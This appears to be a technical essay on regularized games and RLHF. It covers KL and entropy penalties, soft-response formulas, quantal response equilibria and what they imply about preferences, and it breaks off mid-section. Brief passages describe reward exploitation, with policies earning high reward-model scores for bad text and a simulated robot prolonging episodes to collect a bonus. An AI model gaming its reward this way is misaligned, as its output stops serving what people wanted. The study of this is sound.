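# Whose preferences does a regularized equilibrium policy represent?

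## What is a regularized game, and why solve one?

In a regularized game, each player's payoff includes an extra term, the regularizer, that depends on how the player chooses rather than on the outcome. The usual regularizers reward a player for randomizing or penalize the player for departing from a reference strategy. Economists use these games to model people who make mistakes. Computer scientists use them because they are often easier to solve than ordinary games. Most developers who train language models on human feedback solve a one-player version.

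Adding the regularization term usually changes the solution. A developer may set out to find the best way to play a game, or the responses that people like most, and end up with the best policy for a slightly different problem. It is then unclear whether the policy expresses the preferences of the people the developer consulted, those already in the reference policy, or nobody's.

### Policies, payoffs and equilibria

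A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the actions are the possible responses. A payoff is the number a player receives once everyone has acted, and it is usually called a reward when there is only one player. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game if the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1 and a tie gives both players 0. An opponent can always beat a player who only ever chooses one action, so players do better with a mixed strategy, which is a policy that randomizes. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, as Murphy (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each action a third of the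 time. An opponent can exploit any other policy. The exploitability of a pair of policies measures how much the players could gain by switching to their best replies, and it is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that both players also incur a penalty for departing from a reference policy, or anchor, which plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. The one-third policy is no longer an equilibrium. Every action scores zero on average against it, so a player can switch to the anchor and avoid the penalty without losing any points. If the penalty is the KL divergence defined below, with a weight of 1, then in the only equilibrium both players choose rock about 46% of the time, paper 32% and scissors 22%. This policy would be a mistake in the original game, where an opponent who always played paper would win about 0.24 points a round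 against it.

### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities do most of the work in regularizers. Entropy measures how spread out a policy is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

With two options and natural logarithms, a 50/50 policy has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693, which is the maximum. A 90/10 policy has 0.325, and a policy that always picks the same option has zero.

KL divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from an anchor π_ref:

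KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The 90/10 policy has a divergence of 0.368 from a 50/50 anchor, but only 0.037 from an 80/20 anchor and 1.758 from a 10/90 anchor. The penalty on the same policy therefore depends on the anchor, and it is largest when the policy favours something the anchor rarely does.

The first of these figures is also 0.693 − 0.325, because with N options the divergence from the uniform policy always equals log N minus the entropy. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform anchor. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) gives the two-player zero-sum version, which adds β times the first player's entropy to the ordinary payoff and subtracts β times the second player's, where β is the regularization strength. The first player maximizes this total and the second minimizes it. The game has a single solution, a quantal response equilibrium, in which players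 choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best one.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Training language models on human preferences uses the same mathematics, but without an opponent. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these judgements into a reward and trains a model to produce outputs that score highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), from OpenAI, presented an early version for language models. A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summarizing Reddit posts, and it shows the stages clearly.

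The researchers began with a model trained to predict text and trained it further on human-written summaries to produce the reference model, π_ref. Raters then read a post and picked the better of two candidate summaries. The public dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons. Raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

Next comes the reward. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to y′ depends only on the gap between their scores:

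P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores two points higher has about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward means adjusting a neural network's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Each response gets one score, whoever the rater was. The method therefore treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

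The last stage trains a policy π, starting from the reference model, to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy generates, and the average is over both. Some authors, including Halpern and colleagues, write the weight as 1/β, so a large β in their formulas means a weak pull towards the anchor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in practice the reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the program applies the penalty to each word-piece by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it. The method worked well for Stiennon and colleagues. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries.

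This is a game with one player, and its equilibrium is the optimal policy. Suppose there are two responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0, the reference model gives each half the time, and β is 1. Always giving A earns a reward of 1 with a penalty of 0.693, for a total of 0.307. Giving A 90% of the time earns a reward of only 0.9, but the penalty falls to 0.368, so the total rises to 0.532. The optimal policy gives A about 73% of the time and B about 27%, even though A has the higher reward.

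### Why people regularize anyway

In game theory, the main reason to regularize a game is convergence. Two programs that learn rock-paper-scissors by adjusting towards the best reply tend to cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. The average of their play over time may approach the equilibrium while the policies themselves never settle, and Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that nobody has a clear way to average policies stored in neural networks. A KL penalty gives a zero-sum game exactly one equilibrium and draws the policies towards it. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence, but to "a slightly different Nash-equilibrium". *Nash without Numbers* (2026) also mentions using regularizers to choose among several equilibria and to imitate a target style of play, as when researchers tied learned strategies for the board game Diplomacy to records of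 human play.

Another reason to regularize is to keep the learner exploring, because a learner that settles too early on one way of acting stops learning about the alternatives. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on training models to write database queries, describes a run without a KL penalty in which entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy later levelled off. With a small penalty early in training, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy improved for longer. Rewarding entropy directly seems less dependable. In *Magistral* (2025), a report from the French company Mistral, entropy still fell on mathematics problems despite an entropy bonus, while the same bonus raised it far too high on a mix of mathematics and code.

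Another reason to regularize a language model is the quality of its text. A policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, connect this with the loss of fluency and variety that researchers had seen in translation, dialogue and other tasks. They argue that concentrating probability this way would be a problem even with a perfect reward, because people do not want a language model that can only produce one text.

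Finally, developers distrust the reward model because it has learned from a limited range of responses. A policy that moves outside that range can earn high scores for bad text. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the examples of repeated text, sudden changes of language, and readable mathematical reasoning that ends in a badly wrong answer. A penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps the policy within the range where its scores are meaningful, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use one. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) give the same reason in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, where two policies compete to produce the response people prefer. They add that a developer may want to stay close to a policy already known to be safe.

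### Three readings of the result

Most of these reasons for regularizing are practical. Someone who knew the true reward and could compute the exact optimum would have no trouble with convergence or exploration, and no reason to distrust the scores. But the penalty is part of the objective, so it changes which policy is optimal, however well the training works.

The way people choose β makes it hard to treat as a measure of how much anybody cares about staying near the anchor. In the algorithm of Fiegel and colleagues, the best β shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds the players will play, so a researcher who runs sixteen times as many rounds should halve it. This changes the target policy even though the players' payoffs stay the same. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different distances from the reference model, and in some experiments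 they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. *ReToolSQL* lowers β from 0.005 to 0.001 and then to zero at step 80, after which the policy trains on reward alone.

Fluency is the exception. When the model had to continue a story in a given style, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only the style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. They call the term "an important part of the task definition". The reward left out coherence and relevance, which people plainly wanted, and the anchor supplied them.

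One can therefore read the regularized policy as expressing the intended preferences. On this view, the reward captures only part of what people want, and the penalty adds the rest. Korbak and colleagues offer the most developed version. They treat the reference model as a prior and the reward as evidence, so the regularized optimum is the posterior and is itself the target. Beyond the derivation, supporting this reading requires showing that people want what the anchor adds and that a particular β follows from what they want. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on settings of this kind.

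A second reading is that the policy is a compromise between the raters' preferences and the reference model. The objective looks like one because it has a term for each side and β sets the trade-off between them. But a compromise needs two parties, so defenders of this reading have to show that closeness to the reference model works like a preference, that β works like a weight on it, and that the result lies between the two sides in a stronger sense than being affected by both terms. They would also have to say whose preference the second one is, since a reference model reflects both how a great many people wrote and what its developers did with the text.

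The difference between the regularized and the intended solution may instead be an artifact of how the developer solved the problem. If so, it should depend on choices that nobody would defend as preferences, such as the training budget or which earlier checkpoint served as the anchor, and it should shrink as the regularizer weakens. Fiegel and colleagues give grounds to expect this shrinkage in zero-sum matrix games, where the exploitability of the regularized equilibrium in the original game is at most proportional to β. An artifact could still do good or harm, but it would not be evidence of what anyone wanted.

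## How does a regularizer change the solution?

In the example with two responses, the optimal policy gave the better response about 73% of the time. The formula behind that figure solves every one-player problem with a KL penalty. In a two-player game, the same formula applies once for each player.

### One player

Fix a prompt and write r(y) for the reward of response y. A policy π then scores

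J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The easiest way to find the best policy is to guess it and then check that nothing beats it. Multiply the anchor's probability for each response by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

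r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Now substitute this for r(y) in J(π). The anchor's probabilities cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero when π and π* are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. Any other policy falls short of the maximum, β log Z, by β times its divergence from π*. With rewards of 1 and 0, an even anchor and β = 1, the maximum is 0.620. The 90/10 policy falls 0.088 short of that, which gives the 0.532 calculated earlier.

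The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

π*(y)/π*(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

The policy multiplies the anchor's odds between two responses by a factor that depends on their difference in reward and on β. At β = 1, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. If the anchor gives B nine times as often as A, and A has the one-point advantage, then at β = 1 the share of A rises from 10% to only 23%, so the policy still gives the worse response most of the time. A becomes more likely than B only when β falls below about 0.46. A response the anchor never gives has zero probability under the policy, whatever its reward.

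If two responses have the same reward, the factor is 1 and their relative odds stay the same as under the anchor. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) contrasts this with self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself that has already seen a correct answer. In a toy problem with 100 actions, two separate regions earned equal reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty kept both regions in use at every positive β, while self-distillation collapsed onto whichever region the starting policy slightly favoured, even with its own KL penalty. The formula therefore protects variety among equally good answers, but the anchor alone determines their relative odds.

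The scale of the rewards also affects the regularized solution. Doubling every reward doesn't change the solution to the intended problem, because the best response is still the best, but in the regularized problem it has the same effect on the policy as halving β. Adding the same amount to every response's reward changes neither solution.

### Two players

In a game, the value of an action depends on what the other player does. Write u₁(a, π₂) for the first player's average payoff from action a when the second player uses policy π₂. If π₂ stays fixed, the first player faces a one-player problem, and the formula above solves it. The same goes for the second player, so an equilibrium has to satisfy both conditions at once:

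π₁(a) ∝ π_ref,1(a) exp(u₁(a, π₂)/β)

π₂(b) ∝ π_ref,2(b) exp(u₂(b, π₁)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must still be divided by its total. Each policy is a soft response to the other, favouring better actions without ruling out worse ones. With uniform anchors, these are the equations for a quantal response equilibrium, as in Cen, Wei and Chi's *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021). Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) extend this analysis to other anchors in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) use the same conditions in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* for language models that compete to produce the preferred response.

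There is usually no formula for the solution, because each player's policy depends on the other's, but a computer can find it numerically. In a zero-sum game, there is also only one solution. Adding each player's penalty to the opponent's payoff makes the regularized game zero-sum too, and it doesn't change anyone's best reply, since players cannot affect their opponent's penalty. In any zero-sum game, if (π₁, π₂) and (π₁′, π₂′) are both equilibria, then so is (π₁, π₂′). This means π₁ and π₁′ are both best replies to π₂′. But the soft response is the only best reply, so π₁ and π₁′ must be the same policy.

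This argument fails when the players' interests partly coincide. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the "battle of the sexes" to show that a game can have more than one equilibrium. Two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers opera and the other football. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they separate, both get 0. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.25, there is still one equilibrium where both almost always choose opera and another where both almost always choose football. Regularization changes the solutions in this game but doesn't determine which one the players will reach.

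### A worked example

Garrido-Merchán also works through a zero-sum game in which each player has two actions. The row player wins 2 if both players choose their first action, wins 1 if both choose their second, and loses 1 if their choices differ.

Suppose the column player chooses the first action with probability q. The row player then earns 3q − 1 on average from the first action and 1 − 2q from the second. These are equal when q = 0.4. At any other q, the row player would have a single best action, which the column player could exploit. The same reasoning gives p = 0.4 for the row player. These probabilities form the Nash equilibrium, which gives the row player an average of 0.2 a round.

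With an entropy bonus, the soft responses are

p/(1 − p) = exp((5q − 2)/β) and q/(1 − q) = exp((2 − 5p)/β)

At β = 1 the solution is p ≈ 0.489 and q ≈ 0.391. The row player has moved most of the way from 0.4 to the anchor's 0.5, but the column player has moved slightly in the other direction, so it randomizes less evenly with an entropy bonus than without one. This happens because the row player now chooses the first action more often, which lowers the column player's payoff from its own first action. That loss slightly outweighs the bonus for randomizing. At β = 0.2, q is 0.387, even further from 0.5. So a regularizer in a game doesn't necessarily bring each policy closer to its anchor.

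Changing both players' anchor to one that puts 90% probability on the first action multiplies the right-hand side of each equation by 9. At β = 1, the solution becomes p ≈ 0.907 and q ≈ 0.416. Although both players have the same anchor and β, p is almost exactly at the anchor's 0.9, while q stays close to its Nash equilibrium value.

The table gives the results for the intended game, without bonuses or penalties. The row player's worst case is its average payoff against an opponent who knows its policy and plays the best reply. The column player's worst case is the most that such an opponent could win against it. The exploitability of the pair is the difference between these two values.

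| Regularizer | Row, first action | Column, first action | Row's worst case | Column's worst case | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Entropy bonus, β = 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.023 | 0.218 | 0.195 |
| 90/10 anchor, β = 1 | 0.907 | 0.416 | −0.814 | 0.249 | 1.063 |

Compared with the Nash policy, the entropy bonus lowers the row player's guaranteed payoff by 0.177 but raises the most the column player can concede by only 0.018. The lopsided anchor lowers the row player's guaranteed payoff by 1.014 from the Nash level, which turns a favourable game into a badly losing one against a good opponent.

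This weakness is not obvious when the two policies play each other. The row player wins an average of 0.196 a round with the entropy bonus and 0.241 with the lopsided anchor, both close to the correct 0.2. The weakness appears only against an opponent who is not subject to the penalty.

### When nothing changes

In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform anchor, regularization has no effect at any β. All three actions do equally well against the uniform policy, so the exponential factor is the same for each and the soft response equals the anchor, which in this game is also the Nash policy. The same is true of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

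This happens because the anchor coincides with the equilibrium, so it doesn't show that entropy bonuses are harmless in general. When a player randomizes over all the available actions in a Nash equilibrium, those actions must have equal payoffs, or the player would drop the worse ones. With equal payoffs, the player's soft response is always the anchor, so the equilibrium stays the same only if the anchor already matches it. In the worked example, an anchor of 40/60 for both players would leave the solution unchanged at any β, and no other pair of anchors would.

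If the equilibrium never uses some action, no anchor that sometimes chooses that action can preserve the equilibrium, because the soft response also gives the action a positive probability. Similarly, in the one-player case, when the anchor gives every response a positive probability, the regularized policy is optimal for the intended problem only if all the responses are equally good.

### Decisions with several steps

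So far, an entropy bonus and a KL penalty towards a uniform policy have been interchangeable because, as *Will it Blend?* (2018) notes, they differ only by an additive constant. But that constant depends on N, the number of options. When an agent makes several decisions in a row, its earlier choices can affect how many options it has later, so the two may no longer be interchangeable.

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 1, or move to a state with ten actions worth 0.9 each. Without a regularizer, the agent should take the sure reward, since it is worth more than any of the ten actions. With an entropy bonus at β = 0.1, choosing evenly among the ten actions adds 0.1 × ln 10 ≈ 0.23, which raises the value of the second state to about 1.13. The optimal policy then moves to that state 79% of the time.

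With a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, choosing evenly among the ten actions incurs no penalty and earns no bonus. The state is worth 0.9, and the agent takes the sure reward 73% of the time. It still makes the worse choice fairly often because the penalty also applies to the first decision, but the number of later options doesn't affect how often it does so.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that have no external reward and seek variety. An agent that maximizes entropy prefers rooms where more actions are available. Replacing entropy with a KL penalty removes this preference, even when the anchor is uniform, because the penalty subtracts the logarithm of the number of actions from the entropy. *Bayesian regularization of empirical MDPs* (2022) describes the same correction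 as a change in reward, where a KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus after adding β log π_ref(a) to the reward for each action a. With ten actions, a uniform anchor and β = 0.1, this lowers the reward for every action by 0.23, which exactly cancels the entropy bonus for choosing evenly among them.

The values of a state under the two regularizers make the contrast clearer. If Q(a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing optimally, the state is worth

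β log Σ exp(Q(a)/β) with an entropy bonus

β log Σ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) with a KL penalty

The first expression can exceed the value of the best action by up to β log N. The second always lies between the anchor's average and the best action, so a KL penalty can undervalue a state but never overvalue it. Suppose one of the ten actions is worth 1.2 and the other nine are worth nothing. Moving to this state is now the right decision. The entropy bonus values it at 1.20, but the KL penalty values it at only 0.97, because the uniform anchor would rarely choose the good action and departing from the anchor is penalized. An agent with the KL penalty would therefore take the sure reward slightly more than half the time. Both regularizers bias the choice between states, the entropy bonus towards those with many reasonable options and the KL penalty towards those where the anchor already does well.

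An entropy bonus can also distort behaviour when every state has the same number of actions. The agent receives the bonus at each step, so it can gain by prolonging the episode. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, show this with a chain of five positions. The agent starts at one end, loses 0.05 per step, and can finish only by reaching the other end, so the best plan is to get there as quickly as possible. But at the start of training, an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.2 adds about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 for each step it spends wandering. With the weight fixed at 0.2, the agent hardly learned to finish.

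The same thing happened in a more realistic simulation, where a two-legged robot had to walk forward without falling. At one point in training, the robot learned to hold the splits, which prolonged the episode and collected the bonus. It kept doing this for some time after the training program had reduced the bonus to almost nothing.

Yu and colleagues avoided the preference for long episodes by using entropy only to spread out the choice at each step and leaving future entropy out of the value of later states. Across a large set of control tasks, this worked as well as the standard method or better. So at least in these tasks, entropy was useful without that preference, which came from how the algorithm counted the entropy bonus.

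A language model chooses each token from the same vocabulary, so the number of options at each step is fixed, but the length of the response varies. An entropy bonus for each token gives the policy some reason to write more. The KL penalties, by contrast, add up on average to the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, which is why the one-player formula can treat a complete response as a single action.

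### Bonuses that leave the solution alone

Adding a term to the reward doesn't have to change the optimal policy. In reward shaping, developers often give a learner extra rewards along the way to help it find a distant goal. One version, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is zero wherever an episode can end. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the discount factor γ is the weight on a reward one step later. In the discounted sum of these extra rewards over an episode, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't affect this amount, so every policy's total changes equally and the policies' ranking stays the same.

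In the example above, one could set the potential of the ten-action state to 0.23 and take γ = 1. The agent would gain 0.23 on arriving and lose it on acting, for a total of 0.9, so the sure reward of 1 would still be better. The entropy bonus adds the same 0.23, but no later term subtracts it.

A KL penalty isn't a form of potential-based shaping either. Its total depends on how often the agent departs from the anchor, and an agent that copies the anchor avoids the penalty entirely. Potential-based shaping adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy, so adding it to a problem that already has a regularizer doesn't change the regularized solution.

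### How large can the difference be?

For one player, a short argument limits the loss. Write R(π) for the reward that a policy earns in the intended problem, π_best for the policy that maximizes it, and π* for the regularized optimum. Since π* has the highest regularized score, π_best can't have a higher one:

R(π_best) − β KL(π_best‖π_ref) ≤ R(π*) − β KL(π*‖π_ref) ≤ R(π*)

Therefore

R(π_best) − R(π*) ≤ β KL(π_best‖π_ref)

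In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) give this result for problems with many steps, where the divergence is an average over the states the best policy visits. They also prove that as β falls, the loss eventually shrinks much faster than the bound, roughly like exp(−Δ/β), where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. With two responses worth 1 and 0 and an even anchor, the bound at β = 0.1 is 0.069, but the actual loss is about 0.00005 because the policy gives the worse response only about once in 22,000 attempts.

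This bound is less reassuring when the anchor rarely gives good responses. If the best responses have a combined probability of one in a billion under the anchor, the bound is about 20.7β. Suppose these responses earn 1 and all others earn 0. The policy gives one of the best responses more than half the time only if β is below about 0.048. Above this value, it mostly gives responses that earn 0, even though it is exactly optimal for the regularized problem.

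For two players, the same reasoning limits how much each could gain by switching strategies. At the regularized equilibrium, no switch improves a player's regularized payoff, so any gain in the intended game is at most the extra penalty. Switching to a single best reply that the anchor chooses with probability c raises the penalty by at most β log(1/c). The sum of the two players' limits is an upper bound on the exploitability. In the worked example, the bound is 1.39 for the entropy bonus, where the actual exploitability is 0.195, and 2.41 for the lopsided anchor, where it is 1.063.

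With uniform anchors, the bound is β times the sum of the logarithms of the two players' numbers of actions. To bring the exploitability below a target, Cen and colleagues set β in advance to the target divided by four times this sum, which also leaves room for training errors. If each player has 100 actions and the target is 0.01, their rule gives a β of about 0.0003. Zhou and colleagues also use a uniform reference model when they prove their guarantee for the original preference game. A uniform reference suits language models poorly because, as they point out, most responses drawn uniformly would be meaningless. If the anchor is a real model that gives a best reply a probability of one in a billion, the bound on a player's gain at β = 0.02 is 0.41. This is only slightly below 0.5, which is the most a player could gain by switching anyway, because the payoff is the chance of winning a comparison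 and both players win half the time at the equilibrium.

The exponential rate doesn't carry over to games with mixed equilibria. In the worked example, the exploitability under an entropy bonus is close to 0.32β when β is small, so halving β only halves it. In the one-player example, the worse response's payoff is lower by a fixed amount, which is divided by β, so the probability of that response falls exponentially as β shrinks. In a mixed equilibrium, the actions have equal payoffs. The payoffs have to become slightly unequal to keep a player's probability at 0.4 when the anchor is 0.5, and this requires the opponent to change its own probabilities by an amount proportional to β.

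The regularized value that training maximizes can be a poor guide to these losses. Garrido-Merchán considers a choice between actions worth 1, 0.5 and 0. With an entropy bonus at β = 1, the regularized value is 1.680, although no action is worth more than 1. At β = 0.1, it falls to 1.0007 because the bonus is smaller, even though the chance of choosing the best action rises from 51% to 99%. Garrido-Merchán therefore recommends measuring exploitability in the game without the regularizer.

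All of these bounds concern payoffs, but two policies with similar payoffs can make very different choices. Suppose one response is worth 1 and another 0.99, with an even anchor and β = 1. The intended solution always gives the first response, while the regularized policy gives each about half the time and loses only 0.005 in average payoff. Garrido-Merchán notes that in games, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain much by switching may be far from every exact equilibrium, and even its payoffs may be quite unlike those of any equilibrium.

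## What does a quantal response equilibrium say about a player's preferences?

Economists used the soft-response formula to describe people long before developers used it to train language models. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and records the choices, and the formula often matches those choices well with a single fitted value of β. But a good fit doesn't explain why people sometimes choose the lower-paying action. They might have felt like it, misjudged the payoffs, or decided that finding the better action wasn't worth the effort. These explanations can all produce the same choice probabilities, but they have different implications for whether the person would have been better off choosing differently.

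### Payoffs with random disturbances

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) by borrowing a standard model of individual choice. Each player values an action a at its average payoff plus a random disturbance:

v(a) = u(a) + ε(a)

The player takes the action with the highest v. Someone who knows u but not ε can predict only how often the player will choose each action. In equilibrium, each player's u reflects the probabilities with which the others actually choose, so players' expectations about one another are right on average.

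The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the disturbances. In the most common version, each disturbance is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 1.28β. The choice probabilities are then proportional to exp(u(a)/β), as *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) sets out. This is the soft response with a uniform anchor, which economists call the logit form. They usually report its precision, λ = 1/β.

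One data set that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted came from an experiment by Jack Ochs. The row player won 1.11 cents if both players chose their first action and 0.28 cents if both chose their second. The column player won 1.11 cents if the choices differed. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses the first action half the time and the column player chooses it 20% of the time. The row player's bigger prize affects only the column player's probability, which seems odd, since one would expect the row player to choose the first action more often when it can win a bigger prize.

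In *Doing statistical game theory*, Turocy (2016) repeated the fits with modern software and recovered the same equilibria. The table shows how often each player chose the first action. The values of β are in cents.

| Rounds | Row, observed | Row, fitted | Column, observed | Column, fitted | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.366 | 0.383 | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.393 | 0.405 | 0.64 |
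| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.285 | 0.200 | 0 |

In the first 48 rounds, QRE correctly predicts the direction in which each player departs from the Nash equilibrium. The row player chooses the action with the bigger prize more often than in the Nash equilibrium, and the column player doesn't fully exploit this. The fit is almost perfect in rounds 33–48.

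In the last four rounds, each player chose the worse action, given how the other was playing, more than half the time, which no soft response does. The best-fitting equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, with β at zero. Turocy also tried a quicker method, which uses the payoffs against the observed play to find the β that best explains the choices. For the same four rounds, it put λ at zero, which means an infinite β and completely random choice. Four rounds is very little data, but the two methods also gave different estimates for the first sixteen, with a β of 0.99 from the quicker method and 0.54 from the equilibrium fit, so it would be rash to treat either estimate as a measurement of what a player wants.

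### Four explanations for the same choices

In the first sixteen rounds, the row player's first action was worth 0.41 cents on average and the second 0.18 cents, but the row player still chose the second action 47% of the time.

The disturbances may be real tastes. Someone who usually prefers coffee may choose tea one afternoon because they feel like tea, and an economist who recorded only their average preference would see this as noise. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) mentions differences in risk aversion, envy and altruism as possible sources of the disturbances. On this interpretation, the players make no mistakes. They are in an ordinary equilibrium of a game where each has private information about their own payoffs, and the experimenter has written down an incomplete version of that game.

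The disturbances could instead be mistakes. Psychologists developed such models for experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter and rarely got it wrong unless the lights were similar. A player might misjudge payoffs in the same way. *S Equilibrium* (2023) calls QRE "a coherent model of mistakes". But *M Equilibrium* (2018) objects that this model assumes players who can't reliably pick the better of two actions have nonetheless solved the equations for everyone's equilibrium probabilities. Players might learn these probabilities from experience instead, but that makes the model less convincing for games people play only once.

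Economists often don't commit to either interpretation. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, describe both and add that one need not take the disturbances literally. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, attribute the randomness to players' "mistakes" and in the next sentence define each disturbance as "a preference shock".

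Two other accounts start from a penalty instead of disturbances. In *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes* (2000 working paper; published version 2002), Mattsson and Weibull suppose that a person knows which action is better but needs effort to carry it out reliably, and weighs that effort against the payoff. With a suitable measure of effort, the best compromise is the logit form, because it's worth spending more effort to avoid mistakes that lose a larger payoff than those that lose a smaller one.

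Ortega and Braun's *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* gives a more general version. The agent starts with a default policy and maximizes its average utility minus β times the KL divergence from that policy. They call this quantity the "free utility". Developers use the same objective for language models, with the default policy as the anchor, so the solution is the same.

A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015), makes it easier to see what the cost could represent by describing a search. The agent draws a candidate action from its default policy and accepts it with probability exp((u − u_max)/β), where u is the action's utility and u_max is the highest utility available. Otherwise it draws again. Suppose two actions have utilities of 1 and 0, the default is 50/50 and β is 1. The agent always accepts the better action when it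 draws it, and accepts the worse one 37% of the time. It therefore chooses the better action 73% of the time, as the formula requires. An agent with a larger β tends to stop searching after fewer draws.

The last account penalizes information. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2011), a person doesn't know what the options are worth and decides how much to find out, and about what, like an employer deciding how long to interview candidates and what to ask them. The model subtracts β times the mutual information between the true values and the choice from the person's expected payoff. Mutual information measures how much the choice reveals about the values. The solution is again a soft response, with a default policy π₀ in place of the anchor. This default is the person's own average choice probability across all the situations they might be in, and they choose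 it optimally along with everything else rather than being given it. If the options look identical in advance, π₀ is uniform and the formula reduces to the logit form.

When the options don't look identical, the default depends on β. Suppose a risky option is worth 1 with a probability of 75% and nothing otherwise, while a safe option is always worth 0.5. When β is near 0, information is easy to get, so the person finds out what the risky option is worth and takes it whenever it is worth 1. Its default probability is therefore close to 75%. Under Matějka and McKay's formula, this probability rises to 79% at β = 0.2 and 95% at β = 0.4. At β = 0.5, the person always takes the risky option without checking.

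The default also changes the effect of adding a duplicate option. Someone indifferent between a yellow bus and a train might take each half the time. If we add a red bus that differs from the yellow one only in color, the logit form gives each of the three options a probability of one third. A rationally inattentive person who knows that the buses are otherwise identical treats them as one option and still takes the train half the time.

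### What each explanation implies about welfare

If options A and B are again worth 1 and 0 and β is 1, a person chooses A 73% of the time. Would removing B help?

If the disturbances are mistakes, yes. The person averages 0.731 and would get 1 by always choosing A, so free choice loses 0.269.

If the disturbances are tastes, removing B harms the person, because they chose B when they wanted it more. The right measure is then the average of the higher of the two disturbed values. Melo and colleagues note that economists call this the social surplus. For the logit form, it equals the value of a state with an entropy bonus, which here is log(e + 1), or 1.313. Always taking A gives only 1, because A's disturbance averages zero, so choosing freely gains 0.313.

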